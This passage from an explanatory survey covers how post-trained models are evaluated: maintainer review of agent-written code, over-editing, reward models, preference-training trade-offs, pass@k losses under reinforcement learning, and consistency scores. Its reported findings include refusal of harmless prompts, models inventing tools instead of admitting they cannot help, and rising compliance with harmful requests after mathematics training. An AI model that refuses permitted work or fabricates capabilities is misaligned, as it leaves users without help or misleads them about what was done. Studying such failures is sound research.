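Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project, routinely look for such problems. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers work on three projects from SWE-bench Verified: the machine learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

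Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and used the other 31 to check this. Those 31 covered 27 tasks, and a valid fix had failed the tests on only one task. The maintainers knew that a change had passed automatic tests, but not whether a person or a model had written it. They agreed not to mark a change down for adding no tests of its own.

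Maintainers don't always agree about quality, so the study also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%, meaning its changes were accepted half as often as the human-written ones. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

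After the adjustment, acceptance was 24.2 points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If t is the average test score and m the average acceptance rate, then

t − m = 34.9 and t − m/0.68 = 24.2

These equations give about 58% for t and 23% for m, or 33% after the adjustment.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones, and that they never accept bad ones. The 68% comes from only 47 reviews, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the published standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap is well established, but its size depends on the baseline. A baseline of 54% would shrink it to about 15 points, and one of 80% would widen it to about 29.

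The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so they were false passes as described in the last section. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The acceptance rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

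METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. A human developer usually gets comments and revises, whereas the agents had one attempt, and better prompts might have prevented many of the rejections. The models are also now old, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human-written changes, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too wide.

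The study's evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that wasn't the best on the benchmark at its release, cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

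METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, estimated how much work such changes still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR reviewers examined 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. They estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers averaged across the study's tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The maintainers in the 2026 study ignored missing tests, so the gap in that study might have been wider under normal rules.

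### Edits that the task didn't need

Agents' changes are often longer than developers', which makes them slower to review. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measures how much of the extra length is unnecessary by undoing each block of a passing change in turn and rerunning the task's tests. A block counts as unneeded if the tests still pass without it. Suppose a model corrects the median function and also makes it raise an error for an empty list. If no test tries an empty list, the error check counts as unneeded, even though callers may well notice it.

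One study measured unnecessary code in 6,728 passing changes by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation. In the average change, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own fixes. The length of a change is therefore a poor measure of unnecessary code.

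About 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising or hiding an error, and the task's tests didn't detect the change. Whether a block counts as unneeded depends on how thorough the tests are. When Goel and colleagues added a check that compares the program's behaviour with that of the developers' fix, the models went from 2.3 points better than the developers to 4.5 points worse. That check may favour the developers because it treats their fix as the standard.

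Many reviewers would welcome the extra tests that agents added. The team planted small bugs in the changed code on 271 tasks, and the agents' tests caught 68% of them. The benchmark's own tests caught 77%, but the agents' tests caught 23% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. The amount of needed code a model wrote had almost no relation to the number of tasks it solved (rank correlation −0.10).

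### Speed, security and maintainability

Maintainers can miss problems too, especially with speed, which is hard to judge by reading. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the speed-up, while nine made no significant improvement or slowed the program down. For 28 of the changes, the researchers also ran the accompanying tests on the original code. In 17 cases the tests passed there too, so they couldn't have shown that the change helped. A maintainer's acceptance is good evidence that code fits a project, but checking whether it is faster still requires timing it.

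Static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, can check other qualities. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) used two such tools. CodeQL looks for patterns that suggest faults in security, reliability or maintainability, and CodeScene scores how easy the code is to maintain. The paper compared older and newer models on 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108, while DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133 and the older DeepSeek R1 solved 79.

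On the tasks that both models in a family had solved, the newer model's patches were no better by either tool. But the test had little chance of finding a difference, because CodeQL gave the same result for both patches on 66 of the 71 shared Claude tasks and 52 of the 56 shared DeepSeek tasks. Even if all the remaining pairs had favoured the newer model, the result wouldn't have been statistically significant. The shared tasks also exclude those that only the newer model solved.

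On the 71 tasks both models solved, Opus 4.6's patches typically used 0.7% more processor time and 2% more memory than Sonnet 4's, differences too small to matter. Comparing averages across all the tasks each model solved would have wrongly suggested that Opus 4.6's patches were much faster, because the models solved different sets of tasks. On those sets, the tests used an average of 10.2 seconds of processor time with Opus 4.6's patches and 17.9 with Sonnet 4's.

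The tools' warnings are also a poor guide to what projects accept. The projects had merged the developers' fixes, yet CodeQL found more problems after the change than before it in 50.5% of them, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. Few of the warnings on the models' patches concerned security, but Sun and colleagues point out that this reflects the benchmark's tasks and doesn't show that the patches are safe.

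### Reward models for several qualities

When developers train a model on test results alone, the reward covers only correctness. A reward model could also cover readability, speed or security if it can recognize them. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tests whether reward models can do so, using about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. Many pairs show a file before and after a developer improved it for a single purpose, such as using less memory. A reward model is right if it scores the better program higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

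| Accuracy (%) | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM-8B, correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B, all pairs | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

The first two rows show models that are among the best existing reward models. Paul and colleagues call current reward models largely unusable for judging qualities such as speed and security. That seems too harsh for Athene, which does much better than guessing on all five criteria, but both models are clearly weaker on criteria other than correctness.

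The last two rows show the effect of the training data. A model trained only on pairs about correctness judged speed and readability poorly. Adding pairs about the other qualities raised both scores by about 24 points and slightly improved accuracy on correctness. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since the team collected much of its training data in the same way as the test pairs, though from different projects and earlier dates. The results show that the reward model can rank code, but not that a language model trained on its scores would write better code.

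### Preference training can move function and quality apart

*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, by Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), measured both whether code worked and its quality after preference training. The study used pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five small models. Each model generated its own training pairs, in which a program that ran successfully was preferred to one that failed, with no human voting. Prompts for the quality training also asked for things such as readable code.

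The models first went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then either DPO or BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers and avoid the worst. The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+ (the extended version of HumanEval) and the score on CODAL, a benchmark in which a judge model rates code quality out of 10. Each cell shows the results before training, after DPO and after BoNBoN.

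| Model | Starting version | HumanEval+ (%) | CODAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Pretrained | 67.1, 70.1, 71.3 | 1.27, 1.42, 1.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pretrained | 32.3, 47.6, 47.6 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Pretrained | 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 | 0.48, 0.75, 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Pretrained | 28.0, 29.9, 31.7 | 0.19, 0.18, 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pretrained | 39.6, 37.8, 35.4 | 1.15, 1.36, 1.47 |
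| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Fine-tuned | 81.1, 81.1, 81.1 | 7.59, 7.58, 7.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 54.9, 50.6, 48.2 | 5.42, 6.53, 6.46 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Fine-tuned | 31.7, 31.7, 29.9 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Fine-tuned | 62.8, 62.8, 59.8 | 3.35, 3.32, 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Fine-tuned | 64.0, 65.9, 64.0 | 6.19, 6.20, 6.22 |

The pretrained versions made the largest relative gains, but they started very low. CodeLlama's quality score rose 75%, from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. Much of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Fine-tuning alone brought CodeLlama's score to 0.77 and accounted for about 10 of the 15 points that Llama 3 had gained on HumanEval+ by the end of DPO. No pretrained version matched the fine-tuned version of the same model on HumanEval+.

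Among the fine-tuned versions, Llama 3 changed the most. With DPO, its quality score rose by 1.1 points, but it solved seven fewer of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. The other four hardly improved in quality, and CodeLlama got worse. So this training did not generally improve quality for models that could already follow instructions.

The other tests of function also gave mixed results. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems, no fine-tuned version's score changed by more than two points. On EvalPerf, which measures how efficient the programs are, DPO raised scores by 0.5 to 3.6 points for four of the five models and lowered Llama 3's by one point. On EvoEval, which rewrites familiar problems, Llama 3 fell from 39% to 31% on the "creative" ones. Sivapiran and Uddin report that BoNBoN nearly doubled the pretrained Llama 3's score on EvoEval's difficult problems. However, their table gives identical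 results for the model's pretrained and fine-tuned versions on five of the seven problem types, so this may be a copying error.

The quality scores depend on GPT-3.5, an old judge model. It matched human ratings better than the two alternatives the team tried, but its kappa was only 0.38 even when scores within one point counted as a match. Llama 3's gain in quality is therefore less certain than it looks in the table.

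### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check some instructions about how to write code, so these need no judge. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, collected 30 such instructions, including a maximum line length, a limit on the number of branches in a function and a particular comment format. They added five to each problem in two existing benchmarks and tested 31 models.

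The instructions didn't change what the programs had to do, but they usually made the models less accurate. On everyday programming problems, pass@1 fell by an average of 5.8% of its original value when all five instructions came with the request, and by 9.3% when they came one at a time as edits. However, the models followed the instructions better when they came as edits. When the instructions came all at once, the best model, Claude Opus 4, followed all five on only 47% of the everyday problems. Unusually, its pass@1 rose slightly.

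Zhong and colleagues then compared the results with Arena's ratings for coding, which come from more than 800,000 votes. They combined the two measures into one score:

score = α · instruction-following + (1 − α) · pass@1

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. On the everyday problems, the combined score best matched the models' order on Arena when α was 0.7. Instruction-following alone predicted that order better than pass@1 alone. On competition problems, pass@1 was the better predictor.

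The best combination can't do worse than either measure alone, because α can be 0 or 1. The team also chose α on the same models it was trying to predict, so the combination's advantage would probably be smaller on other models. Still, a mixture did best on both benchmarks, by what the team calls a clear margin. The Arena voters hadn't given these 30 instructions, so following them may be a sign that a model is careful with requests in general.

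### What votes add to tests

These results support one of the better arguments for preferences, which is that people can react to anything they notice, such as a confusing layout or a game that is awkward to control, whereas tests, like rubrics, cover only what someone thought to specify. Zhong and colleagues cite Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code suggestions. Its model rankings correlated weakly or even negatively with scores on popular coding benchmarks. The disagreement shows that the votes measured something the tests didn't, though it doesn't show which ranking is better.

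Voters can notice more if they can run the code. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a voting site that runs both programs, so people can click through a web page or play a game before choosing. They asked 15 models to predict 4,731 of the votes, with ties as a third option. Thirteen predicted better when they also received the results of running the programs, such as screenshots. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, about the same level as CriterAlign, but another model's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

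Zhuo and colleagues didn't run a benchmark's tests on the programs voters compared, so their results can't show how often voters prefer a program that would fail. An older paper, *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), compared human preferences with the correctness, efficiency and security of code, and found that people's choices could be poor on qualities other than correctness.

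Votes and tests therefore work best together. Someone who tries the third median function on a single list will see the right answer and probably won't notice that the function has rearranged the list. A test that compares the list before and after the call would always catch this, but someone has to think of writing that test.

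## Gains and losses that an average conceals

Developers usually average results over many prompts, whether those results come from votes, rubrics or tests. The average can rise while a model gets worse at some tasks, fails questions it used to answer correctly, or solves fewer problems when it has several attempts. Developers can often find these losses in the results they have already collected.

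### Across tasks

Suppose developers compare a model after preference training with the version before it. The new version wins 62% of comparisons on chat, 45% on reasoning and 40% on code. If 60% of the prompts are chat, 25% are reasoning and 15% are code, the overall win rate is

0.60 × 62% + 0.25 × 45% + 0.15 × 40% = 54.5%

That is a fair summary for someone who sends this mix of prompts, but a programmer would be better off with the old version.

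Splitting the results makes each estimate less precise. With 1,000 prompts, the 40% on code comes from 150 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the loss is fairly clear. With 100 prompts, it comes from only 15 comparisons, which is far too few to establish a loss.

### Question by question

When questions have known answers, an evaluator can check which ones changed. Suppose a model gets 350 of 500 questions right before training and 352 after. The score has hardly moved, but the individual results might look like this:

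| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 310 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 42 | 108 |

Training fixed 42 questions and broke 40. A paired comparison by item uses only these 82, because the other 418 don't favour either version. If training made no difference overall, each changed question would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

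p = 2 × [ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m) ] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of changed questions and m is the smaller of the two counts. If the counts are equal, p is 1. For 42 and 40, p is 0.91, so there is no sign of an overall change. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The gain of 0.4 points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, compared with 5.7 if the two scores had come from separate sets of 500 questions.

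Now suppose that 30 of the changed questions test reasoning, and that training fixed 8 of them and broke 22 (p ≈ 0.016). On the other questions, it fixed 34 and broke 18 (p ≈ 0.04). If 125 of the 500 questions test reasoning, accuracy on them fell by 11.2 points while accuracy on the rest rose by 4.3. These changes nearly cancel out in the overall score, so it conceals both.

However, an evaluator who searches enough categories can find an apparent change by chance. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten categories each p-value must be below 0.005, and neither 0.016 nor 0.04 is. If the evaluator had chosen only these two groups before seeing the results, the threshold would be 0.025 and the loss in reasoning would count as significant.

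A result that isn't significant after correction doesn't show that reasoning is unharmed. The evaluator could collect new reasoning questions and test only those, or compare the two groups directly. If training had affected both groups in the same way, splits as different as 8 to 22 and 34 to 18 would occur about once in 1,000 cases (by Fisher's exact test). That difference would be significant even after correcting for ten categories.

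Some of the 82 changes may also have nothing to do with training, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model answers each of 250 questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives the same result on the other 250. Two runs of this model would differ on about 80 questions. Such changes are equally likely in both directions, so the sign test remains valid, but the evaluator would have to repeat the runs to tell how many of the 40 broken questions reflect a lost ability.

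*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that models' overall scores correlated at 0.98 or more between repeats of the benchmark, but only 79% of individual test runs received the same verdict all three times.

### Across attempts

A single-attempt score can also conceal how successes are spread across problems. Suppose model A solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, while model B solves five of them 90% of the time and never solves the other five.

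| | One attempt | At least one of ten right | All of four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 97% | 0.8% |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | 33% |

B is better with one attempt, but A overtakes it with two, by 51% to 49.5%. A is the better choice for someone who can run ten programs and keep one that passes its tests, while B is better for someone who will use the only answer they get. If training turned A into B, pass@1 would rise by 15 points and pass@10 would fall by 47.

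### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's lower scores on some public language tests are the best-known example of an alignment tax. Xiao and colleagues define this tax as a loss compared with the model after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI reduced InstructGPT's losses by continuing to train it on ordinary text during reinforcement learning, though some remained.

Mathematics scores fell in some later work. SimPO (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO, reported that preference training generally lowered scores on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, such as the grade-school problems in GSM8K. One possible cause is that DPO can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer while making both less probable. For Llama 3, Meta added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Developers also began to include more mathematics in training. Olmo 3's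 mathematics score rose by 14.5 points during DPO, as the first section showed.

Preference training can improve reasoning when the preference pairs target it. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) fine-tuned Falcon2, an 11-billion-parameter model, on the solution steps in GSM8K. They then made rejected steps by replacing the digits in correct steps with random digits, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

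| Accuracy (%) | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| AQuA (harder algebra) | 31.5 | 30.7 | 35.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 16.7 | 17.3 | 18.7 |

None of these abilities was clearly worse after training. The gain on AQuA is less certain than it looks, because the test has only 254 questions and the number of right answers rose from 80 to 89. The p-value is 0.004 if training corrected nine wrong answers and introduced no new errors, but 0.34 if it corrected 40 and introduced 31. The published accuracies would be the same in both cases.

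Some losses are in abilities that standard benchmarks don't measure. Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate participants in experiments, which requires a model to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this on transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, measuring how much probability each model gave to what participants did. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people's behavior better than its further-trained version.

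The differences are small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The trained models' greater certainty in their predictions doesn't fully explain the gap. Binz and colleagues call the gap a form of alignment tax. It isn't inevitable, because a model fine-tuned on records of human choices predicted people better than its base model did, even in new experiments.

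### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually raises pass@1. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether it also lets a model solve new problems or only makes the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after such training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 mathematics problems that they kept out of training:

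| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model was nearly three times as successful as the original with one attempt (pass@1), but it solved about 5% fewer of the problems with 256 attempts (pass@256). Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came later, so stopping early would have kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. In a separate comparison of six training algorithms, three did not lower pass@256 on these problems.

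Yue and colleagues also published lists of which problems the models solved. On a competition with 30 problems, a base model solved 23 at least once and the trained version solved 19, losing four and gaining none. In a range of about 50 programming problems, another model went from 23 to 20 after training, losing four and gaining one. These lists support the view that training rarely enables a model to solve new problems, but the samples are too small to establish a loss (sign test, p = 0.125 and 0.375).

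They conclude that this kind of training draws out solutions the base model could already produce, and often loses some of them. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly but more mildly concludes that current training mostly preserves what the base model can solve and seldom expands it. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), other work has found occasional correct solutions that the base model could not originally reach.

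### Lucky answers

One reply is that pass@k gives base models too much credit, because a model allowed hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). They used an 8-billion-parameter judge model to check the reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

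They also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose 20% of a model's reasoning traces are correct, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Correct reasoning averages 0.64 above that and faulty reasoning 0.16 below, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But this argument applies to groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover a problem the model solves so rarely that most groups contain no right answer.

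The measure depends on the judge. If the judge rejects sound but untidy reasoning, that could explain the result, since base models often write less clearly. Accepting lucky answers can't explain it, because that error would help the base model. Yue and colleagues had already checked by hand the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, they found at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses seldom pass every test. Lucky answers are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

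### Testing the crossover

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the published crossovers could be due to chance. In a crossover, the trained model is ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Separate error bars at each number can't show that a crossover is real, because pass@50 and pass@51 reuse almost the same attempts. Yang compared the models on the same problems and drew a 95% band around the whole curve of differences. A crossover counted only if the entire band was above zero at one number of attempts and below zero at a larger one.

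On nine publicly available trained models, only one crossover met this standard, and only narrowly. It failed after a Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. Yet the tests could easily have missed real crossovers. For one model, Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each had only a 21% chance of detecting the expected loss.

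The limit on answer length also changed the result, because shorter limits made one base model look worse than it was. At 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of its answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and most unfinished answers counted as wrong. The crossover was absent at that limit, uncertain at 16,000 tokens and clear at 32,000.

Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new competition problems, 128 attempts at each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base in percentage points.

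| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts | Clear crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So the loss occurs in some models but not all. Two models of each size are too few to show that larger models avoid it. In controlled runs on another 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version given only supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

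Yang's most informative results are for individual problems. One base model solved two competition problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Most hard problems became easier, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts the 1% to 0.01%, the 92% falls to 2.5%. Pass@1, the usual score, would fall by less than one point, so it would hardly show the loss.

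Hard problems are vulnerable because they provide little feedback. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples eight answers, 92% of groups contain no right answer, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. Its remedy is to train normally on problems with enough correct attempts and keep the model close to its base on the risky ones. This preserved rare solutions in a study of 3,000 prompts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training lacks a way past this limit and that a curriculum can provide one.

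*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why some loss may be hard to avoid. It treats training as shifting probability among solution strategies that many prompts share. Once the strategies are specialized, so that what helps on some prompts hurts on others, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on at least one prompt. But pass@k falls only if the loss reaches the hardest prompts, so the theorem is compatible with Yang's 7-billion-parameter models, neither of which showed a clear loss.

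### Comparing alignment methods on five qualities

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, looked for trade-offs outside mathematics. They started from one fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B and trained it further with DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on rejected answers. A judge model compared most of the results with reference answers, one quality at a time.

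No method was best at everything. DPO and KTO did best on factuality with unfamiliar prompts. DPO was also best at proactivity, which means offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. But its answers were long, so it scored poorly on conciseness, and PPO best balanced proactivity and conciseness. Overall diversity hardly differed between methods, but one of its three components, which measures how similar in meaning a model's answers to the same prompt are, showed a loss of variety for every method except ORPO.

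The largest differences were in safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing. Only one of the three sets of requests resembled the training data.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Similar to training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
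| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

The four methods differ by less than six points on familiar requests, but on DataAdvisor they range from almost no unsafe answers to one in two. None of the models refused more than about 2% of harmless prompts at the same sampling setting, so these improvements didn't come from refusing everything.

The judge agreed with people on 98.4% of safety verdicts and 77.6% of factuality verdicts, but on only 63.2% of conciseness verdicts. Because each verdict had only two options, 63.2% may not be far above chance, so the findings on conciseness are weaker than those on safety. The people checked answers from larger models than the ones in the comparison. LLaMA-7B dates from 2023, so the ranking of methods may not apply to current models. The trade-offs resemble those in Sivapiran and Uddin's coding study, where Llama 3 had a higher quality score after DPO but solved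 fewer problems.

### Side effects of reasoning training

Training for reasoning can also cause damage outside the tasks it rewards. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool or uses one that can't do the job. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a clock for the current time. Then they gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one, so that the right response was to admit it couldn't help. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason and then call tools:

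| Score (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn tool use | 13.6 | 23.5 |
| Simple instructions (IFEval) | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| Complex instructions | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Hallucination with no tool | 34.8 | 90.2 |
| Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | 54.7 | 100.0 |

The model became better at using tools but much worse at recognizing when it had none. An evaluator who measured only tool use and instruction-following would have missed this decline and seen a large gain and two small losses. Training only on grade-school mathematics, without tools, also increased hallucination.

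Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. When they trained the same model to call tools without reasoning first, hallucination with no tool available rose only to 41.4%. But that version also learned less. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the version that reasoned first, so some of the difference in hallucination may come from how much training changed the model.

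The effect was also much smaller in newer models that let users turn reasoning on and off. With no tool available, turning reasoning on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% in Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's increase amounts to about four answers out of 296, which could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

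Mathematics training can also make models less safe. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight open models on GSM8K and found that the rate at which they complied with harmful requests rose by about 5 points on average. Training the models only to copy text from similar questions made almost no difference, so exposure to the wording of mathematics problems wasn't the cause.

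The quality of the reasoning in the training data mattered more. Yan and colleagues used a model to edit a set of longer solutions into two versions, one that included shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, and one that removed them. Training on the shortcuts raised harmful compliance in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. After training on the cleaner solutions, harmful compliance fell in five of the eight models but still rose by an average of 1.8 points, because it rose by 29.2 points in one model, Mixtral. Without Mixtral, it fell by an average of 2.1 points. Someone who read only the overall average would conclude that the cleaner data still made models less safe, although most became safer.

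### Right every time

For many users, a model that is right every time is worth more than one that is usually right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model attempted each prompt six times. If c of n attempts are right, the probability that k randomly chosen attempts are all right is

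pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The strictest score multiplies pass^4 across the four prompts in a family, so all 16 chosen attempts must be right. A model that is right on 23 of its 24 attempts at a family scores only 1/3, because pass^4 for the prompt with the mistake is 5/15.

| Model | Single attempts right (%) | All 16 right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
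| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 86% on the strict score. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on the strict score. Refusals of harmless prompts account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

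The average alone doesn't determine the strict score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across prompts, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does better because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts. Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from prompts a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. Repeating a request can expose the second kind of error, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will seem consistent.

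Averages over tasks also conceal differences. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. The lower setting would therefore suit a user who wants quick answers about pictures much better than one who wants letters counted in a word.

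These scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong during development. People make mistakes on them too. Individuals answered the original prompts correctly 90.8% of the time, and all four people who tried a prompt got it right in 63% of cases.

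## Turning several measures into one decision

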